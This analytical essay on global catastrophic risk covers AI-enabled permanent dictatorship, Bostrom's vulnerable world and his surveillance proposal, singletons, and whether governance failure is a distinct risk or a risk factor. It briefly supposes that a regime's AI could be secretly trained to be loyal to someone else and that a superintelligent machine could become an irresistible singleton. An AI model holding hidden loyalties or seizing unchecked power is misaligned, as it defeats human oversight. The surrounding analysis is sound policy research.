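The historian Bret Devereaux, discussing the fictional rulers of *Dune* in *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026* (2026), writes that "no man rules alone", since even an absolute ruler depends on close followers to carry out his orders. Those followers can refuse, as they did in August 1991, when Soviet hardliners attempting a coup ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers would not do it, and the coup failed within days.

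*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could remove this limit, because a ruler would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire, officials who might be disloyal or workers who might strike. Surveillance would also need fewer people. The East German secret police used about 90,000 staff, and many more informers, to watch 16 million people. AI systems could monitor every conversation in a country without informers.

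Succession is still a weakness of personal rule. Deng introduced term limits to make successions in China orderly, and Xi Jinping has abolished them, as Prospect points out. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that a future regime could write its ideology and aims into an AI system that lasts indefinitely. The system might advise each new leader or rule directly.

Lasting for a thousand years would still require extraordinary stability. If a regime has a constant yearly chance h of falling, its chance of surviving that long is

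(1 − h)^1000.

At 1 per cent a year, this is about one in 23,000. For an even chance, the regime would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent. AI would therefore have to protect a dictatorship almost completely against revolt, foreign attack, economic failure and changes of belief all at once.

In the 80,000 Hours profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare considers stable totalitarian regimes a significant but unlikely danger. Such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. A dictator would also face the alignment problem of getting AI to do what he intends, and whoever trained the regime's AI could secretly make it loyal to someone else. Progress in alignment would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it would also make AI more dependable for a tyrant.

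Some people doubt that any tyranny could be permanent. In the online discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a sceptic argued that plans to breed a lasting line of rulers fail within a few generations, because the children of exceptional parents tend to be closer to average. Another participant replied that a regime might use genetic engineering to make its subjects docile. Neither argument is conclusive, because the sceptic's evidence comes from human rulers and the reply depends on technology that does not exist.

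### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The strongest argument for strong global governance is that some future technology may make the world impossible to survive without it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

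Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people and states have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

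He describes several kinds of black ball.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt, in every country |
| Powerful states gain by causing destruction | Whoever launches nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation | Global governance able to restrain states |
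| Many people each do a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| A technology hides a fatal accident | A physics experiment turns the Earth into "strange matter" | Caution by everyone able to use it |

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The world has avoided the first case partly through luck. Making a nuclear bomb happens to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If it had required only household materials, no treaty between governments would have been enough.

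He also argues against waiting for a clear warning. The superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them and still achieved only limited disarmament. A blogger could publish instructions for a biological weapon tomorrow, and a policing system that takes years to build would come too late.

### The surveillance proposal and its critics

To show what near-perfect policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 a person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

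A simple calculation shows why he considers something so extreme. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the penalty, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose that each tries to release a pathogen that could kill billions, and that the police stop each attempt with probability r. The chance that nobody succeeds is

r^8000.

To give an even chance of safety, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 11,500. A single country could defeat the system by refusing to take part, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy. Bostrom therefore thinks that protection against such a weapon would require both policing within states and strong governance between them.

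The system would also have to avoid accusing innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse 8 million people to find those 8,000. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate no higher than one in 10,000.

Critics question whether surveillance would be necessary. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticizes Bostrom's proposals. In the discussion of that essay, one participant defended him by pointing out that his claim applies only if such a weapon exists. Another replied that even then, excellent vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could also stop the pandemic, and that no familiar government would be likely to use mass surveillance well. The vaccine point is strong because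 a good enough vaccine would protect people even after an attack that the police had missed. It is uncertain whether anyone could produce and distribute one in time.

Hanson's 2018 reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, casts doubt on the premise that killing always gets easier. It quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg's finding that nuclear weapons and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar. These are useful corrections, but they have little bearing on a pathogen that copies itself, since most of the killing would then cost the attacker nothing.

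Bostrom recognises that his system could help despots and calls it "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that it would be ready for use by anyone who gained control of it. He suggests building the capacity in advance but leaving most of it unused, and requiring several independent bodies to approve any use. These safeguards might fail in the kind of emergency the system was built for, because frightened officials would have the best excuse to bypass them. Bostrom leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger.

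### A singleton need not be a state

Power could become concentrated even without a world government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. The machine might enforce only a few rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise be almost undetectable. A moral code that everyone followed might also qualify, if its followers treated each other better, making it in everyone's interest to join. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, but a bad singleton would put the whole world at risk. Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not to form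 eventually.

The case against world government has a gap. A dominant AI project or the winner of a war could become a singleton without any treaty, and weak global governance makes both easier. Someone who fears permanent tyranny therefore has reason to both want and fear institutions that can stop one country or company from gaining such power.

### When does the protection cost too much?

Suppose that stronger institutions would cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10 to 6 per cent, but add a chance t of permanent tyranny. Let the harm of the catastrophe be 1 and the harm of the tyranny be k. The institutions reduce the total expected harm only if

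k × t < 0.04, or t < 0.04/k.

| How bad tyranny is, compared with the catastrophe | Added chance at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| One quarter as bad | 16% |
| Half as bad | 8% |
| Equally bad | 4% |
| Twice as bad | 2% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.4% |

By Caplan's estimates, moving from many countries to one raises the risk of tyranny by about 25 percentage points over a thousand years, or about 2.8 points a century if the risk is spread evenly. On those figures, world government would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than about 1.4 times as bad as the catastrophe. An agency that inspects laboratories should add far less risk than a single world state.

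The result also depends on whether humanity would recover from the catastrophes the institutions prevent. If it would recover from nine out of ten, the institutions reduce the chance of a permanent loss by only 0.4 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about permanent losses, and thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, should reject the institutions if they raise the chance of permanent tyranny by more than that. People who care most about the distant future should therefore be especially cautious about powers that nobody can reverse.

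Very large estimates of the future's value raise the stakes of both extinction and permanent tyranny, so they do not justify protecting against extinction without regard to the risk of tyranny. Huemer (2020) assumes that humanity could last a million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years. That makes 100 trillion lives, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected loss of 100 million lives. A permanent tyranny could ruin the same 100 trillion lives, so an equally small chance of it would be about as bad if those lives were not worth living.

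The sign of t is the most doubtful part of the calculation. Suppose the chance of permanent tyranny is 3 per cent without stronger institutions, mostly because someone might win a war or an AI race. If the institutions prevent two-thirds of that risk but add a 1 per cent risk that someone abuses them to impose permanent tyranny, the total falls to 2 per cent and there is no trade-off. Nobody has reliable estimates of either effect, and both would depend heavily on how governments designed the institutions.

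### Narrow powers

Global governance could take a form between the present system and a world state, with institutions that have strong powers over a few dangerous activities and none over anything else. Inspectors could enter laboratories that work with deadly pathogens, or data centres that train the most capable AI models, but have no say over taxes, speech or elections. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent devastation. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of equipment. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

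A global body's narrow powers can grow. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council added hundreds of names to a list of suspected terrorists whose assets every member state had to freeze, and the UN gave the people on it no court in which to challenge the decision. One of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, sued in Europe, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the European Union had violated his rights by applying the freeze without a fair hearing. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year to review such cases. The sanctions did real harm, but a court outside the UN's control could rule against their enforcement, which would have been impossible under a single world authority.

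Another safeguard is the right to leave, which prevents an institution from binding its members permanently. But the state most likely to leave may be the one that others most need to restrain, as North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. Powers that expire unless members renew them have a similar weakness, because a single rival might block the renewal. Such limits suit dangers that develop slowly enough to allow a response. They might leave too little protection against a weapon that one person could use to kill billions, and Bostrom warns that partial measures cover only some cases.

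Today's system is far from a world state. The US federal government's annual spending is about 2,000 times the UN's regular budget. UN peacekeepers belong to member states' armies, and five countries can each veto any UN use of force. The number of UN members has nearly quadrupled since 1945, the opposite of the consolidation that Caplan feared. The present order has all three features of Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition, although inspections and treaties make it less anarchic in some fields.

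Giving international inspectors modestly more power would therefore still leave the world much closer to anarchy than to global tyranny. Bostrom observed in 2019 that governments' ability to monitor their own citizens was growing much faster than effective global governance. If AI makes a lasting dictatorship possible, that dictatorship will probably begin in a national government that already has police, soldiers and data centres. The UN has no police, soldiers or data centres of its own that could stop it.

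## Is governance failure a distinct risk, or a factor that raises others?

Writers on catastrophe have classed weak global governance as a risk in its own right, as a factor that raises other risks, and as a weakness in the whole system. They mostly agree that it matters but disagree on how to count it, and the choice affects estimates of total risk and decisions about who should act. "Risk factor" is the most accurate label for governance collapse, though there are good reasons to record it separately.

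### The case for a separate entry

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 list of twelve risks is the clearest precedent for treating governance failure as a distinct risk. They put bad global governance in its own class because it arises from policy choices, not from nature or a new technology. International institutions do fail for reasons that better vaccines or asteroid defences would not fix, such as vetoes, unpaid dues and rivalry among members.

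Governance failure also affects many dangers at once. The loss of inspections, outbreak reporting and diplomacy would weaken protection against several hazards, whereas a failed vaccine programme exposes people to one disease. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published in 2018) describes a similar danger as a "meta-level existential threat". In its example, AI causes unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda. None of these is a catastrophe, but together they could damage international cooperation so badly that states could no longer deal with AI, engineered organisms or climate change.

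A danger missing from official lists may have nobody responsible for it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed catastrophic risks under a US law on managing them and looked for ways to reduce each one. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, but not the breakdown of international cooperation. An official who used this list to assign work would put nobody in charge of the institutions that reducing several of these risks depends on.

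The most ambitious argument is that humanity could lose its future by never managing to act together. People might survive for millions of years without learning to settle conflicts or limit destructive competition. A list of hazards would omit this loss because nothing would have killed anyone. This is the only argument here that would make governance failure an existential risk by itself. The other arguments are that it has its own causes, affects many dangers and suffers from official neglect, but all of these can also be true of a risk factor.

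### How Ord measures a risk factor

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as something that lowers it. Ord borrowed the idea from public health. Death statistics group deaths by cause, such as lung cancer or heart disease, but researchers can also ask how many of those deaths would not have happened if nobody smoked.

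A factor's contribution is

total existential risk now − total existential risk without the factor.

In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord applied this to war between great powers. He imagined pressing a button that made such a war impossible for the next century. He thought this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. His estimate of the total was one in six, so the contribution of great-power war is

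1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60,

or about 1.7 percentage points. He thought that all natural risks together could not be much higher than one in 10,000 a century, which is less than a hundredth of that.

Ord's figures also suggest that great-power conflict raises existential risk mainly by making new technology harder to manage. He put the existential risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000. Even if all of that risk came from great-power wars, it would account for only 6 per cent of the 1.7 points. Most of the rest would have to come through larger dangers, such as AI that does not do what its developers intend (one in ten) and pandemics (one in 30).

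By the same arithmetic, the harm from losing an agreement depends on how large the affected risk already was, as well as on how much it rises. If the loss made AI risk a tenth higher than Ord's estimate, it would add one percentage point to the total risk. If it doubled every natural risk, it would add only a hundredth of a point.

*The Precipice* mentions a breakdown of the international order as a possible risk factor but gives no figure for it. The estimate for great-power war is a poor substitute, because institutions can collapse without such a war. In the interview, Ord guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a risk factor, partly because it strains relations between countries, but that estimate covers only one source of strain.

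Ord reviewed his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. None of the figures had moved far from his original round numbers. He recalled what he had written about great-power war but did not re-estimate its contribution.

Ord raised his estimate of the nuclear risk because Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was due to expire, and funding had collapsed for groups that work on arms control. The treaty's expiry is a failure of governance, and Ord had already counted it under nuclear war.

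### A weakness in the whole system

Liu and colleagues start from the hazard, vulnerability and exposure of disaster studies and express the relation as

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Vulnerability and exposure determine how much harm a hazard can do, but Liu and colleagues think existential risk research has focused too much on the hazard itself.

They divide vulnerabilities by how they arise, and institutions appear in several of the groups.

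| Kind of vulnerability | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From human existence itself | People need food, water and air |
| Passive | Nobody has built a protection | The world lacks effective global institutions |
| Active | Existing arrangements work badly | Narrow bureaucratic interests block cooperation |
| Intentional | Someone keeps the weakness for a purpose | Nuclear forces can launch on a warning that may be false |

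The groups call for different remedies, since governments have to create missing institutions but reform ones that work badly. A collapse would mostly enlarge the passive group, because it would remove existing protections.

The multiplication in the formula is a strong argument for working on shared weaknesses. Suppose four hazards contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 percentage points of risk. Halving the largest removes 2.5 points, while reducing a weakness common to all four by 30 per cent removes 3 points. This advantage disappears if the weakness is not common to all four, or if it is much harder to reduce than the largest hazard.

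Liu and colleagues also argue that a minor shock can cause a fragile society to collapse, citing histories of past civilisations in which small shocks had large effects. But those collapses were regional, and people survived them, so they are weak evidence that a minor shock could end humanity's prospects everywhere. Liu and colleagues accept that a vulnerability leads to catastrophe only if something external triggers it. In their formula, the risk is zero when the hazard is zero, however bad the institutions are.

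*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a catastrophe in three parts: a critical system that fails, a way for the damage to spread across the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it, which is where governance mainly belongs. If nobody manages to deflect an asteroid, for instance, its impact might spread dust through the atmosphere, blocking sunlight and destroying food production.

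Avin and colleagues look for such failures at three levels: individuals, institutions, and the level above single institutions. If a dangerous pathogen escaped from a laboratory, a researcher might have lacked skill, the laboratory might have had too few staff, and international monitoring and enforcement might have been too weak. Separating these levels is more precise than blaming "bad governance" because each failure needs a different remedy.

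The framework's table of eight scenarios shows which systems would fail and how the damage would spread. The table leaves out failures of prevention, because including them would have split each scenario into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that began because nobody paid to monitor animal diseases would need a separate entry from one that began in a laboratory. The framework is therefore least developed on prevention, where international institutions matter most.

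Ord's approach and these frameworks are compatible. Governance collapse is a possible event, so it makes sense to ask how likely it is and how much risk it would add. Weak governance is a condition that already exists to some degree, so it is better described as a vulnerability.

### Counting the same risk twice

Problems start when someone adds a risk factor to a list of hazards. Suppose the existential risk over a century is 8 per cent if institutions hold and 14 per cent if they collapse, and the chance of collapse is 30 per cent. The total risk is

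0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 14% = 9.8%.

If collapse were impossible, the risk would be 8 per cent, so collapse contributes 1.8 percentage points. The table divides these invented figures among hazards without accounting for any overlap between the hazards.

| Hazard | If institutions hold | If they collapse | Overall | Part due to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4% | 7% | 4.9% | 0.9 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 0.6 |
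| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Total | 8% | 14% | 9.8% | 1.8 |

The overall figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war already include the 1.8 percentage points. Adding a row for "governance collapse, 1.8%" would count them twice and wrongly raise the total to 11.6%. It would be the same mistake to add deaths from smoking to a list that already includes every death from lung cancer and heart disease.

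Adding the row would be correct if the other estimates had assumed that institutions hold. Estimates made on that assumption add up to 8 per cent, and adding 1.8 gives the correct total of 9.8. Anyone combining estimates therefore has to know what each one assumes about institutions, and published estimates often don't make this clear. A separate row would also be correct for any harm that the listed hazards don't cover. If collapse had a further 0.2 per cent chance of causing permanent stagnation without AI, disease or war, only that 0.2 would belong in the new row.

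Counting every catastrophe that follows a collapse can also overstate the harm collapse causes. In the example, 43 per cent of existential catastrophes happen after institutions have collapsed (4.2 of the 9.8 points). But the risk would still have been 8 per cent with working institutions, so more than half of those catastrophes would have happened anyway. Collapse is responsible for only 1.8 points, or 18 per cent of the total.

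Even the 1.8 points could be too high if something else causes both the collapse and the danger. Suppose a bitter rivalry between great powers would cause the collapse, and would raise the risk to 11 per cent even if the institutions survived. Saving the institutions would then prevent only the rise from 11 to 14 per cent, so collapse would contribute 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points.

Risk factors can also overlap, as Ord explained to 80,000 Hours. Suppose great-power war and governance collapse do extra harm only when both occur, and together they raise the total risk from 6 to 10 per cent. Ruling out either one would remove 4 percentage points, so each contributes 4 points. Ruling out both would still remove only 4. The contributions of several factors therefore cannot be added to find the total risk they cause.

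### Objections to the category

The end of a treaty does not kill anyone directly. That is a good reason not to call it a hazard, but it is little evidence of how much risk it adds. A more serious objection is Ord's doubt about scenarios in which two disasters combine. If two unrelated events each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. Ord considered a one in 20 chance of extreme climate change that made extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. If that extinction risk starts at one in 10,000, the extra risk is less than 0.005 percentage points.

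Governance collapse adds much to existential risk only if it is fairly likely and worsens the largest hazards. If collapse had a 30 per cent chance of happening and would raise the risk from AI from 10 to 11 per cent, the possibility of collapse would add 0.3 percentage points to that risk. The case for treating collapse as important therefore depends heavily on its effect on AI and engineered pandemics, and long scenarios involving several small disasters add little to it.

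The lack of an agreed probability of governance collapse is a bigger difficulty. The amount collapse adds to existential risk is its probability multiplied by the extra risk it would cause. If the probability is between 10 and 50 per cent and the extra risk is between 1 and 10 percentage points, collapse adds between 0.1 and 5 percentage points. That is a fiftyfold range, and nobody has shown that the true value lies within it.

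Estimates for accepted hazards are often rough too. Ord says in *The Precipice* that his numbers are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). But he did give those hazards a number, whereas Pamlin and Armstrong left theirs for governance blank. Any ranking that places governance collapse above or below nuclear war is therefore close to guesswork. A government can still decide whether to pay for more inspectors, because that decision depends on what the inspectors would achieve, not on the total risk from governance failures.

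The term "governance failure" is also vague enough to seem to explain everything. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that humanity would die out only if its ability to learn about a threat and respond to it also proved insufficient. If that insufficiency counts as governance failure, then governance failure contributes to every extinction by definition. That claim would be true, but it would not help anyone decide what to fix.

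In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that strict limits on existential risk as a field may be difficult to set, and they see value in studying slow or cascading failures as well as sudden ones. This is a fair defence of open-ended research, but an estimate needs firmer limits. Researchers can set them by asking about particular functions. How much longer an outbreak would go unreported if the World Health Organization stopped working, for instance, is a clear question even though the answer would be uncertain.

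Political bias is harder to remove. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the field to one group's values, and that the study of catastrophe should be separate from judgements about which forms of society are good. Defining governance failure raises the same difficulty. The White House sees global regulation of AI as a threat to American values, while many other governments see the lack of it as the danger, so a researcher who calls either position a failure of governance is taking a side.

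A partial reply is to measure what institutions do before judging whether it is good. People with opposed politics can agree on whether inspectors entered a site or how long a government took to report an outbreak. Arnscheidt and colleagues similarly study extinction and collapse rather than "existential risk", because defining that term requires judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction. But researchers still have to choose which functions to measure, and they cannot learn from inspection counts whether an institution treats weaker states fairly.

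Finally, attention to governance could draw people away from specific hazards. Ord warned 80,000 Hours that his concept of a risk factor was dangerous because people could use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Better education might lower existential risk, for example, but so many people already work on it that one more would make little difference, and that person might achieve far more by working on a neglected hazard.

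Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh reply that studying one kind of risk need not come at the expense of another. That is true of ideas, which can help several fields at once, but less true of money and staff. A better safeguard is to ask anyone proposing to reform an institution to name the hazard the reform would reduce and the step in the causal chain where it would help. A proposal for faster outbreak reporting easily meets this requirement, while a general campaign for "stronger multilateralism" does not.

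Ord also thought it was dangerous to ignore risk factors. He observed that people concerned about existential risk may admire someone who works on asteroids but not see that someone trying to reduce tension between the United States and China is working on the same problem. By his estimates, the second person is working on a much larger part of it.

### What the label changes

The label affects what people study and whom they hold responsible.

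| Label | Main research question | Who might take charge | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct risk | How likely is it, and how bad? | An office for that risk | Counting its effects twice |
| Risk factor | How much lower would total risk be without it? | An office that compares all risks | Treating a correlation as a cause |
| Vulnerability | Which protections depend on the same institution? | The bodies that run those protections | Producing long lists without priorities |

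Labels can also influence funding. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American funder, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risk, according to Cremer and Kemp. The last category, the most general, received about 11 per cent of the total. The figures don't show how much went to governance, because a grant for AI or biosecurity can pay for work on treaties. A separate label for governance would make that spending easier to see.

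Treating governance failure as a distinct risk would not guarantee more money for work on it. Nuclear war has been a recognised danger since the 1940s, but Ord reports that the field lost its main donor when the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of its funding, withdrew. Funders' priorities may matter more than whether a danger is classed as a distinct risk.

A large contribution to risk also doesn't make something the best use of money. In the earlier example, suppose a fund could either lower the chance of governance collapse from 30 to 29 per cent or cut the risk from engineered pandemics by 3 per cent of its present level. The first option removes 0.06 points of risk (0.01 × 6) and the second about 0.09 (0.03 × 3.1), so the pandemic project is better if the costs are equal. Avin and colleagues make the general point that a measure that helps against several risks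 does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

It is probably best for governments to give governance its own entry in a risk register without adding it to the total risk. The entry could name an office responsible for monitoring the institutions that several plans depend on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly argue that managing extinction risk means maintaining favourable conditions, such as good global governance, as well as monitoring particular hazards. Plans for AI, pandemics and nuclear war could each list the international functions they rely on. If all three relied on the same crisis channel, governments could then see that losing it would affect all three.

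### Could governance failure be existential by itself?

Whether governance failure is a distinct risk depends partly on what the term includes. If it includes harmful governance, a permanent world tyranny would qualify, because it would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Collapse is harder to classify as a distinct existential risk, because people who lose international institutions can build new ones.

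The answer also depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a collapse lowers the chance that humanity ever achieves lasting cooperation from 60 to 5 per cent, and that only futures with such cooperation have much value. The best futures are still possible, so in one sense humanity keeps its potential. But expected value has fallen by more than 90 per cent, so the collapse could count as an existential catastrophe even though people might still recover.

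The clearest candidate for a permanent collapse is the unchecked competition among future minds that Bostrom described in 2002. It could happen without anyone starting a war or releasing a pathogen. However, it requires minds that can copy themselves quickly, and one could call the competition itself the hazard. The lack of an authority to restrain it would then be a vulnerability in Liu and colleagues' formula.

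Without some force of that kind, a collapse is unlikely to be permanent. If survivors had only a 1 per cent chance of rebuilding working institutions in any year, the chance that they would still have none after 500 years would be

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%.

If the yearly chance of recovery were 0.1 per cent, it would take about 5,000 years to reach the same level. For the failure to last, that chance would have to stay extremely close to zero. But the world rebuilt much of its international order within a few years of the Second World War.

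A long delay before institutions recover could still lead to an existential catastrophe. If existential risk were 14 per cent a century without working institutions and 8 per cent with them, the chance of a catastrophe within 500 years would be about 53 per cent without them and 34 per cent with them. Most of the danger during the delay would come from AI, disease and war, so governance collapse would be a risk factor rather than a distinct risk.
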